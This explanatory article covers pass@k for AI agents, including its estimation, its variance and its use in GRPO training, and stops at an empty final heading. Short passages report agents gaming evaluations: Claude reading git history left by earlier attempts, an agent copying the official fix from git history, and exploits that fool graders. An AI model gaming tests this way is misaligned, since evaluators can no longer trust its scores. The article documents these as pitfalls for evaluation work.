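# Pass@k for AI agents: what it measures, how it is estimated, and its use in directing sampling and training compute to hard tasks

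## Agents, attempts and graders

Pass@k is the probability that an AI system solves a task in at least one of k independent attempts, averaged over a set of tasks. With k = 1 it is the ordinary success rate, while a larger k, such as 100, gives credit for tasks the system solves only occasionally. Researchers first used it for models that write short pieces of code, and they now report it for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out longer tasks. Developers who train agents also use it to allocate compute, since a task that an agent usually fails but sometimes solves looks like a good candidate for more attempts. This use is controversial because a low score can have several causes, and more attempts fix only some of them.

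### What happens in one attempt

An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, divide an agent into a model that decides on actions, tools that carry them out, and a harness, the program that runs the loop between the two. The choice of harness can substantially change an agent's success rate. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the same model, Devstral-2, in two harnesses, and it fixed 63.5% of a set of real software bugs in one and 34.9% in the other.

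In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of jobs that can run for three hours, each task has a written instruction, an isolated computer environment with the necessary files and programs, runtime settings, and an automatic check of the result. The agent reads the instruction, inspects files, runs commands, reads the output and continues until it stops or runs out of time. An attempt is one complete run, from the untouched starting environment to the state the agent leaves it in.

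That final state matters more than the agent's last message. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked. The attempt succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. If a customer wants the cheapest direct flight on a certain day, the agent has to search, compare fares, enter the passenger's details and pay, and it can go wrong at any step.

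An agent can also fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random, so the same instruction can lead to different opening moves. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Runs can differ even at temperature zero, which should make them identical. In ten runs at that setting, one of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved between 18.2% and 21.4% of the tasks. They point to floating-point rounding, parallel computation and the way servers batch requests together. Tiny differences then grow, because each action and its result become part of the text the model uses to choose its next action. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

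Attempts at the same task can diverge over mundane choices. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, mentions which application to open first, how to read an ambiguous form field, and whether to retry a failed operation. Outcomes varied most on complex tasks that involved several applications, where agents make more of these choices. The machine an agent runs on also affects the outcome. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, removing the limits on computing resources raised one model's success rate on a coding benchmark by 6 percentage points. Some attempts began by installing large software packages, which works on a machine with ample resources but crashes a small one. Anthropic also noticed, without measuring it formally, that scores varied with the time of day, probably because response times did.

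### The grader and the success probability

The grader, or verifier, is the automatic check that marks an attempt as passed or failed. For the flight example, it could be a few lines of code that check the database for exactly one new reservation, with the right passenger on the right flight. Code graders are cheap to run and give repeatable results, but they tend to reject valid solutions that their author did not foresee. Anthropic also describes graders that use a second language model to apply a written rubric. These handle open-ended work better, but can give different verdicts on the same attempt. Pass@k is calculated from pass-or-fail results, so benchmarks that award partial credit need a threshold for passing. Li and colleagues count a task as solved at 95% of the full reward, and separately report how many reach 100%.

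The success probability, p, is the chance that a single attempt passes for a given agent, task and grader. Milletarì and Kundu stress that p is fixed, though usually unknown, so repeating the task can change the outcome but not p. If the booking agent has p = 0.25, a quarter of its attempts will pass over a very long series. Eight attempts might give two passes, or four, and about one time in ten they will give none. The pass rate is the observed share of passes, c out of n attempts, and is only an estimate of p.

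Since p depends on all three factors, a task is "hard" here if this agent's attempts rarely pass this grader. A better agent may complete the same booking easily. If the grader's author typed the wrong airport code, p would fall to zero for every agent that books the correct flight.

### Where pass@k came from

The idea grew out of program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, where trying many candidates was already normal. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) translated line-by-line descriptions of programs into C++ code. A model proposed up to 100 translations of each line, and a search procedure combined them, compiled the result and ran it against test cases until a program passed. Using only the top translation of each line solved about a quarter of the problems, and a budget of 100 trials raised that to 44.7%. The paper called its measure "success rate at B", where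 B is the budget of trials. The trials were not independent, because the search worked down a ranked list and used compiler errors to avoid lines that looked faulty.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) credited Kulal's group with pass@k and applied it to independent samples from Codex, an early OpenAI language model for writing code. They tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems that each ask for a short Python function and come with unit tests, small programs that check whether the function behaves correctly. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

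The score jumped because HumanEval had enough problems with low success probabilities for repeated sampling to make a large difference. The paper prints three problems on which Codex's success probabilities were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. One sample will nearly always miss the last of these, while a hundred samples contain a correct answer about four times in ten. These scores no longer show what current models can do, but pass@k is still used, along with a formula from the same paper for estimating it.

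### How agents differ from code completion

The number of attempts hardly mattered for code completion, but agent attempts are expensive enough that it has to be rationed. A sample from Codex was one short function. Agents in Bjarnason and colleagues' study used an average of about 426,000 tokens and 31 tool calls per attempt, on fairly modest tasks. On the longer tasks that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, fifteen models averaged 262.5 model calls, 94 minutes and 27.3 million tokens per attempt. At list prices, that is about $48 per attempt, or $397 for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model they tested, though discounts for reused text would lower the bill. Chen's group drew 200 samples for each HumanEval problem. Drawing 200 from GPT-6 Astra for just one of Li and colleagues' tasks would cost around $79,000 at list prices.

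Agents also change the things they work on. A user can ignore a bad code completion, but an agent may already have acted on its mistake. *Planarian* (2026) lists deleted files, wrongly installed packages and incorrect database entries among the possible damage, and argues that trying several alternatives requires a way to restore the environment between attempts. Benchmarks can do this by starting every attempt from a fresh copy. In ordinary use there may be no copy to restore. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives sent messages, submitted forms and completed payments as examples of actions that are hard or impossible to undo. If four attempts on a live airline site left the customer with three wrong tickets and one right one, pass@4 would still count them as a success.

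Knowing which attempt worked is a separate problem. Chen and colleagues recognized it in code completion, where users don't supply unit tests with their requests. For a further trained version of Codex, 100 samples included a correct function on 77.5% of problems, but picking the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability succeeded on only 44.5%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found a similar gap in mathematics. With enough samples, nearly every problem had at least one correct answer, but majority voting and learned scoring methods stopped improving before 100 samples.

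Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, argue that most deployments have no usable check on answers, though a few areas do, such as code with a test suite or proofs in a proof-checking language. With agents, there may be no sign that another attempt is needed, which can be a worse problem than choosing badly among several answers. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examined an inexpensive model on airline customer-service tasks. No tool reported an error when a run broke the airline's policy, so an operator had no signal to try again. High pass@k is most useful where a reliable grader is available when the agent is used.

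### Learning from a group of attempts

Training is one setting where graders are available, because developers can choose tasks that come with them. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a procedure in which the model attempts a task, a checker examines the answer, and the model gets a fixed reward if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. Training then makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Attempts made for training are usually called rollouts.

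A reward of 1 does not by itself settle how large the adjustment should be. A pass on a task the model always passes is no news, while a pass on one it nearly always fails is worth a good deal. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that predictor with a comparison among several attempts at the same task. The method's name is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, and the attempts under comparison form a group. Each attempt i, with reward r_i, receives an "advantage":

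advantage_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes the steps of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

If two of eight attempts at the flight booking pass, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, it would have received +2.65 and the seven failures −0.38 each, so a pass is reinforced more strongly when passes are rare. Some variants leave out the division by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that this removes a bias toward tasks with nearly uniform results but gives less weight to tasks where a few attempts pass and the rest fail. Either way, the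 calculation uses only the grader's verdicts, so an attempt that passed by fooling the grader gets the same advantage as one that booked the flight correctly.

Now suppose all eight attempts fail. Every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and no attempt differs from it. If all eight pass, every reward is 1, the mean is 1, and again no attempt differs from it. The standard deviation is zero in both cases, and the usual convention, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Spend Rollouts*, explain, is to set all the advantages to zero. **A group in which every attempt passes, or every attempt fails, gives the model no learning signal about the task.** The developer has still paid for eight attempts. (Some versions of GRPO also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, and that penalty remains, but it carries no information about how to book a flight.)

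How often this happens depends on p. With eight independent attempts, the chance that all fail is (1 − p)^8 and the chance that all pass is p^8. For the three success probabilities from the Codex paper, and for an even chance, that gives:

| Success probability p | All eight fail | All eight pass | Mixed group, some signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 96.1% | under 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 0.17 | 22.5% | under 0.1% | 77.5% |
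| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.9 | under 0.1% | 43.0% | 57.0% |

Groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail are wasted, and the all-correct groups become more common as the model improves. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for mathematical reasoning, found that the share of problems with all-correct groups kept rising during training, so fewer problems had any effect on the model. The system therefore discarded uniform groups and kept sampling until the batch was full of mixed ones. The score on a mathematics competition rose from 42% to 50% when the developers added this step, but it was the last of several changes made in sequence, and their order may have affected the size of the gain.

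Larger groups help on hard tasks. At p = 0.005, a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, contains at least one pass about 27% of the time, compared with 4% for a group of eight. If p is zero, no group contains a pass, whatever its size.

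## What pass@k measures

For a single task, pass@k follows directly from the success probability p. As with the training groups above, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and in every other case at least one passes:

pass@k for one task = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the flight-booking agent with p = 0.25, that gives 68% with four attempts and 90% with eight.

A benchmark has many tasks, each with its own p. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of pass@k for a benchmark, which is the average of the formula's values on the individual tasks.

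### Why the order of averaging matters

Suppose an agent always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the other half. Its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 50%, because extra attempts change nothing. A second agent has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task. Its pass@1 is also 50%, but its pass@10 is 99.9%, since ten failures in a row happen only about once in a thousand times. Averaging the success probabilities across tasks before calculating pass@10 would wrongly give 99.9% for both agents.

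Most benchmarks fall between these extremes. The middle row of this table shows an agent whose success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Success probabilities across tasks | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 1, half at 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| All at 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The three agents differ because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply when p is small and then flattens out. Raising a task from p = 0 to p = 0.5 adds 99.9 points to its pass@10, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.1. Uneven success probabilities therefore cost more on the low side than they gain on the high side. Jensen's inequality, a general theorem about curves that flatten in this way, turns this into a bound, which Barakat and colleagues state for pass@k:

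pass@1 ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k

An agent that always or never succeeds is at the lower limit, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task is at the upper limit.

Pass@k for large k can't be calculated from pass@1 alone, because problems differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 competition mathematics problems. The model solved a problem on 27% of attempts, on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

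### Why large k depends on the hardest tasks

The shortfall, 1 − pass@k, is the average of (1 − p)^k over tasks, where p is a task's chance of being solved in one attempt. Each task's term shrinks quickly as k grows unless p is tiny. After 100 attempts, the chance that a task remains unsolved is about 1 in 38,000 if p = 0.1, 37% if p = 0.01, and 90% if p = 0.001.

As a rule of thumb, k attempts will almost certainly solve a task whose per-attempt success probability p is well above 1/k, and will probably fail to solve one whose p is well below it. Pass@100 is therefore roughly the share of tasks with p above 1%. Wang and colleagues point out that as k grows, the tasks with the smallest p determine the remaining gap between pass@k and 100%.

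How fast the shortfall shrinks depends on how many tasks lie close to p = 0. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(α−1), the shortfall for large k is proportional to k^(−α). An even spread has α = 1, and its shortfall is exactly 1/(k + 1), which gives the 9.1% and 1.0% missing from the middle row above. With α = 0.5, more tasks lie near zero, and cutting the shortfall by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that a benchmark score follows this kind of power law if and only if the density of its tasks has such a tail near zero. This is why the average can improve slowly even though the chance of failure on each solvable task falls exponentially. Tasks with p = 0 add a fixed amount to the shortfall that more attempts cannot reduce.

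When k is large, some improvements also barely change pass@k. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 on a task adds 0.02 points to its pass@10, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 8.7 points. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of k between 2 and 32 for this sort of comparison, arguing that larger values reward flawed reasoning that reaches the answer by chance and make models harder to tell apart. That range comes from work on reasoning questions. With agents, the cost of each attempt will often force a smaller k.

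### Attempts that learn from earlier ones

The formula assumes that attempts on a task are independent, that each starts in a fresh environment, and that the same agent makes all of them. The grader must also be reliable for the result to measure ability, and the extra attempts are useful only if someone can identify one that passed.

Independence here means independence between attempts on the same task. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, try to fix 75 real bugs in Python projects, six times each. About 60% of these attempts passed. When the model retried the failures from scratch, 29.8% passed. Independent attempts produce this kind of drop when tasks differ in difficulty, because the failures come disproportionately from the hard tasks, so the drop is not evidence of dependence.

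Many agents, however, retry with a record of what went wrong. Their attempts are therefore not independent, which can raise or lower the chance that at least one succeeds. On a multiple-choice question with four options, for example, four independent random guesses include the right answer 68% of the time, but an agent that remembers its earlier guesses and never repeats one will always find it within four.

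Memory of a failed attempt can also lead a model to repeat it. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested small code models on short Python problems with up to eight retries. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 74.9% of the problems when each retry started afresh and 68.8% when it could see its failed program. Adding the test output to the failed program made no difference. Models that saw their earlier code wrote a nearly identical program in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh retries. At 7 billion parameters, the difference in solve rates was no longer statistically significant.

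With Ye and colleagues' more capable agent, by contrast, four forms of memory raised the retry success rate by 5.5 to 9.9 points, though none of the gains was statistically significant. Some of the gains also shrank when Ye and colleagues ran each project's full test suite, because agents that had seen earlier test results more often broke something else. So it's unclear how much memory helps a given agent. Either way, "solved within k tries" with memory measures a different system from the one pass@k describes, so the two numbers shouldn't be in the same column of a results table.

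The opposite failure is a retry that changes nothing. When Verma turned off random sampling, the model returned the same program byte for byte each time, so eight attempts were no more likely to succeed than one.

### Shared conditions and leftover files

Attempts can influence each other even when no memory is deliberately passed between them. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal evaluations by reading the git history (the log of code changes) left by earlier attempts. Shared conditions can also make attempts fail together, for instance when they all run short of RAM on the same machine.

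Suppose a server is overloaded on half of all days, and an agent always fails on those days but succeeds 80% of the time on the others. Its overall success rate, p, is 40%. If it makes five attempts, each on a randomly chosen day, it has a 92% chance of at least one success, as the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k predicts. If all five attempts fall on the same day, the chance is only 50%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share a hidden condition but are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one success can't exceed the formula's value. This is Jensen's inequality again, with good and bad days in place of easy and hard tasks. The theorem does not cover cases where information leaks from one attempt to the next, which can raise the chance above that value.

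The evaluation protocol in *ThunderSync* (2026), a system for speeding up agent training, guards against both problems. Each attempt starts with the environment and the agent's history reset, and with no feedback from earlier attempts. Evaluators may replace an attempt if the infrastructure breaks, but mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets count as failures. Rerunning failures that only look like technical faults would give the agent more than k tries.

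A fresh environment can still contain the answer. Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, report an early run in which an agent searched a project's git history, found the official fix and applied it. Restoring the same files before every attempt would make the attempts independent, but each would have the same access to the answer, so the formula would hold with an inflated p. The researchers removed the later history before their main experiment.

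### Several agents instead of one

The same agent, with the same settings, has to make all k attempts. When Chen and colleagues tuned the temperature of one Codex model, 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The higher temperature helps pass@100 because it makes the samples more varied. If a developer reports each score at its best temperature, part of the difference between the scores comes from the change in temperature.

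A developer with a budget for two attempts might also want to split it between two different agents. Magnuson and colleagues introduced pass_X@k in November 2026 to measure this. For one task and k agents with success probabilities p_1 to p_k, the quantity is

pass_X@k = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_k)

and the benchmark score is again the average over tasks. To estimate it, they run each agent n times and use its share of failed runs in place of each 1 − p. With three runs each of two agents, one of which passes c times and the other d times, the estimate for a task is 1 − (3 − c)(3 − d)/9.

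Using two agents can solve many more tasks than using one if they are good at different things. If one always solves only the first half of a benchmark and the other always solves only the second half, running either agent twice gives 50%, but running each once gives 100%. Magnuson and colleagues looked for this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. One agent debugged with a shell, which can run any command, and the other with an interactive debugger, which pauses a program so that the agent can inspect it. They tested two open models and kept the rest of the set-up the same.

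| Model | Two shell runs | One shell, one debugger | Two debugger runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 62.7% | 60.3% | 55.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.7% | 60.0% | 47.8% |

In a single run of each, the agent with a debugger seemed to solve problems that the agent with a shell couldn't. But two runs of the same agent also solve somewhat different problems by chance, and the apparent specialization was much smaller over three runs of each. Pairing a shell-only agent with one that had both tools did help slightly, giving 65.6% and 66.3%, about a percentage point better than two runs of either.

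A second agent is worth adding if it does better on the tasks that the first still fails. Iyengar's data suggest that this condition is hard to meet. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B come from different companies, yet their success rates on individual mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.80, so they mostly struggled with the same problems.

### Tests are not attempts

A subtler mistake is to count unit tests instead of attempts. The standard formula for estimating pass@k takes n attempts, c of which passed, and calculates the chance that k of them chosen at random include at least one pass. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens if n is instead the number of unit tests run on a single attempt and c is the number of tests passed.

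In one example, a program passes 4 of its 10 tests and another passes 2 of its 5. Both have failed the task, but for k = 5 the pass@k formula returns 0.976 for the first and 1.000 for the second. Applied to tests this way, the formula gives the chance that five randomly chosen tests include at least one that the program passed, which isn't a useful thing to measure. The second program gets a perfect score because it has only five tests, so all of them are chosen, including the two it passed.

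On a benchmark of simulated agents, this mistake produced pass@5 scores between 0.959 and 0.975, while counting complete attempts gave scores between 0 and 0.125. Jiang and colleagues describe the mistake as current practice, but they demonstrate it only in their own CodeBench software and do not survey other leaderboards. Partial test results also overstated a real agent's success in a small trial. On five SWE-bench Verified tasks, the agent's programs passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but fixed only one of the five bugs.

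### Guessing

A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has p = 0.25, so it passes at least once in ten independent tries 94% of the time. The calculation is valid, but the grader checks only the chosen letter, so it can't distinguish knowledge from chance. The ten guesses are also useless to the person who asked, since they include all four options 78% of the time. The flight-booking agent has the same p and pass@10, but it would be unlikely to book the right flight by luck.

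For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026), a study of training for reasoning, left pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), an earlier paper with the same main title as Jiang and colleagues' work, raises the same concern about math problems with numerical answers, where enough tries can also produce the right number by chance. It proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the attempts are correct. With τ set to 0.5 and many attempts per question, the random guesser scores close to zero. But such a threshold also hides rare genuine solutions, which pass@k is good at finding. For agents, it seems better to estimate how likely a blind guess is to pass each task and to treat tasks where that is likely separately.

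### Choosing one answer out of k

Most users want one answer, so a deployed system has to choose among its attempts, a procedure known as best-of-k selection. Iyengar writes its chance of success as a product:

P(submits a correct answer) = P(a correct answer exists) × P(the system picks it, given that it exists)

With a perfect grader, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. A method that chooses among those attempts can succeed only if one of them is correct, so pass@k is an upper limit on its success rate. Chen and colleagues describe this limit as what an oracle that knows the unit tests would achieve by picking the best sample.

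Without an oracle to identify correct samples, a system can score far below its pass@k, as in the code and mathematics experiments described earlier. *Large Language Monkeys* reports that on many mathematics problems, only a few of 10,000 samples were correct. Majority voting fails on such problems because it selects a common wrong answer over a rare correct one. Voting is therefore least likely to help on the tasks that raise pass@k at large k.

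### When the grader accepts wrong answers

An imperfect grader weakens this limit. Suppose an agent gets a hard task right 1% of the time, and the grader accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. The probability that an attempt passes is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%. If the system submits a random attempt from those that passed, and nothing if none did, Iyengar's formula gives the last column here:

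| Attempts | At least one passes the grader | At least one is right | System submits a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 63.4% | 16.8% |

The measured pass@100 is nearly perfect, but even perfect selection would reach only 63.4%, and this system reaches 16.8%. More attempts will hardly help, because only about one in six passing attempts is right, and that proportion stays the same as more are drawn. On an easier task, where the agent is right half the time, the system would reach 95% with the same grader. A grader can also reject right answers, in which case measured pass@k may be lower than what a better selection method could achieve.

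Evidence from real graders supports the point about hard tasks. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) grouped problems by how many samples a model needed before one passed, then had human experts check the passing answers. Wrong answers made up a larger share where the model had needed more samples. (Exploits, in which an agent passes by getting around the task, are one source of wrong passes, but ordinary mistakes that the tests miss have the same effect on this arithmetic.)

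In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models resample until a program passed the original HumanEval tests, then checked it against a much larger set of tests. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first set and failed the second. For some of them, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in that comparison. The study also gave a correct program a value of 1 and tried various penalties for a faulty one that passed. Even when compute was free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty exceeded the value of a correct program, the best number could be zero. The models are old now, but any grader that accepts some wrong answers still creates a trade-off between finding a correct answer and accepting a wrong one.

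Checking each answer several times helps less than one might hope, because graders tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. A majority vote among such judges accepts more right answers than a single judge does, but also more wrong ones. If wrong acceptances grow by a larger factor than right ones, the ceiling on success falls. This happened on those mathematics problems, but not on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

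## Estimating pass@k and its uncertainty

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k requires the success probability p, but an evaluator observes only c passes in n attempts. The simplest way to measure pass@k is to run k attempts on each task and record whether any passed, but this gives only one yes-or-no result per task. Running more than k attempts and averaging the results over different groups of k gives a much steadier estimate.

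### Counting subsets

Suppose the flight-booking agent makes ten attempts and three pass. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten. A pick contains no pass only if all five come from the seven failures, and there are 21 ways to do that. The other 231 picks contain at least one pass, so the estimate of pass@5 is 231/252, or 0.917. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimate for one task is

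1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. This is the formula that Chen and colleagues introduced for Codex.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true pass@k. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) give a short proof in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*. Any five of the ten attempts, chosen before they are run, are independent, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^5. The same is true of each of the 252 possible subsets of five. The subsets overlap, so their results are related, but the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values even when the items are not independent.

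A simpler estimate substitutes the pass rate into the original formula, giving 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. For three passes in ten attempts and k = 5, this is 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.832. This is equivalent to drawing five attempts with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn more than once. The chance of drawing only failures roughly doubles, from 0.083 without replacement to 0.168.

If p really is 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.832, so in this case the shortcut happens to be exactly right and the unbiased estimate is too high. But an agent with p = 0.3 passes exactly three times in ten only about a quarter of the time, and the other counts matter too:

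| Passes in 10 attempts | Chance of this count if p = 0.3 | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.1% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 23.3% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| 6 or more | 4.7% | 1 | 0.990 or more |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0.832 | 0.760 |

The plug-in estimate is 7 points too low on average, again because of Jensen's inequality. A success count below its expected value lowers the estimate more than a count equally far above raises it.

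With 50 attempts instead of ten, the bias shrinks to 1.4 points. Chen and colleagues found that it did not fully disappear even when n was more than five times k. An evaluator who uses the plug-in and pays for more attempts will therefore tend to see the score rise although the agent has not changed, and two teams with different values of n can't compare their results fairly. (Counting the subsets that contain no failures gives the matching estimator for pass^k, the chance that all k attempts pass.)

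### Computing the formula, and why n must be at least k

The binomial coefficients become enormous. C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58, and dividing one such number by another can cause numerical errors. Chen and colleagues avoid this by cancelling common factors first, which leaves a product of c ordinary fractions:

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) × … × (1 − k/n)

For the booking agent this is 3/8 × 4/9 × 5/10 = 1/12, and 1 − 1/12 is 0.917 again.

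The published code for estimating pass@k returns 1 if fewer than k attempts failed. That is correct when the number of attempts, n, is at least k, because every set of k attempts must then include a pass. But if someone calls the function with five attempts, no passes and k = 10, it also returns 1, a perfect score for an agent that failed every time. The calling program has to check that n ≥ k.

Walder and Karkhanis use a theorem that Kolmogorov published in 1950 to prove that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists when the number of attempts, n, is smaller than k. For example, with one attempt and k = 2, an estimator assigns a number a to a failure and b to a pass, so its expected value is a(1 − p) + bp, where p is the probability that an attempt passes. This is linear in p, but the true pass@2 is 2p − p², so no choice of a and b makes the two equal for every p. In general, the expected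 value of any estimator based on n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k has degree k.

### The error on a single task

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one experiment. Its variance depends on how much the subsets overlap. Two subsets with no attempts in common give independent results. If they share r attempts, they contain only 2k − r different attempts between them, so both consist entirely of failures with probability (1 − p)^(2k − r), rather than the (1 − p)^(2k) of independent subsets. Averaging the difference over all pairs of subsets gives the exact variance:

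variance = sum over r from 1 to k of [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × [(1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k)]

The first bracket is the chance that two randomly chosen subsets share exactly r attempts. Milletarì and Kundu derive this result and note that it is a special case of the theory of U-statistics, which are averages over all subsets of a fixed size. Hoeffding worked out the variance of U-statistics in 1948.

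With p = 0.3, n = 10 and k = 5, the variance is 0.044 and the standard error is 0.21, so a typical estimate for this one task is off by about 21 percentage points.

When n = k, there is only one subset of k attempts, so the estimate is either 0 or 1. The variance is then (1 − p)^k − (1 − p)^(2k), as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) also show in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. For the same agent with five attempts, the standard error is 0.37. Increasing the attempts from five to ten cuts the variance by more than two thirds.

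For n much larger than k, a simpler expression is nearly exact:

variance ≈ k² p (1 − p)^(2k − 1) / n

Walder and Karkhanis derive this variance approximation from Hoeffding's theory. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) derive it more simply in *MaP*, a method for tracking models during training. The estimated pass rate has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k has slope k(1 − p)^(k − 1), so a small error in the pass rate is multiplied by about that slope. In the example with p = 0.3 and k = 5, the approximate variance is about 30% too low at n = 10 and about 3% too low at n = 100.

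The variance peaks at p = 1/(2k), where the derivative of p(1 − p)^(2k − 1) is zero. For pass@10, the worst case is a task the agent solves one time in 20, and for pass@100, one time in 200. The peak variance is about 0.18 × k/n, so doubling k requires twice as many attempts to keep the worst-case error the same. The next table gives exact standard errors, in percentage points, for one task with 100 attempts.

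| Success probability p | True pass@10 | Standard error of pass@10 | Standard error of pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 94.4% | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.05 | 40.1% | 13.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 9.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 3.1 | 0.3 |

Below p = 0.05, the error shrinks in absolute terms but keeps growing relative to the true value. At p = 0.001, it is three times the true value, because most experiments give an estimate of zero and a few give 10% or more. Pass rates in this range are therefore the noisiest guide to which tasks should get more attempts.

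The table also helps explain a disagreement about the variance of pass@k. *MaP* recommends pass@k as a low-variance measure, while *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) rejects it partly for its high variance. Each can be right, depending on how hard the tasks are. With the same attempts, pass@10 has a smaller standard error than pass@1 when p is above roughly 0.23, and a larger one below it.

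### No passes at all

In practice p is unknown, so evaluators put the pass rate c/n into the variance formula. If no attempt passed, the estimated pass@k and its estimated error are both 0. Milletarì and Kundu caution that this does not establish that p is zero. The estimated error is 0 because the calculation treats p as zero, and an agent with p = 0 would fail every time. Similarly, if every attempt passed, the calculation treats p as 1 and gives an estimated pass@k of 1 with an estimated error of 0.

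A better question is which values of p could plausibly have produced ten failures in a row. The chance of n failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 0 successes in 10 attempts, the interval for p runs from 0 to 0.26, and after 0 in 100 it runs from 0 to 0.03. Since pass@k rises with p, its upper limit after n failures in n attempts is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). An agent that has failed all ten attempts could therefore have a pass@5 as high as 78%. If n = k, the upper limit is always 95%, so k failures in k attempts are very weak evidence about that task's pass@k.

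These zeros can also make the benchmark's error bar too small. A task with no passes adds nothing to the estimated noise, so the score can look more precise than it is when the agent fails every attempt on many tasks.

### Noise within tasks and differences between them

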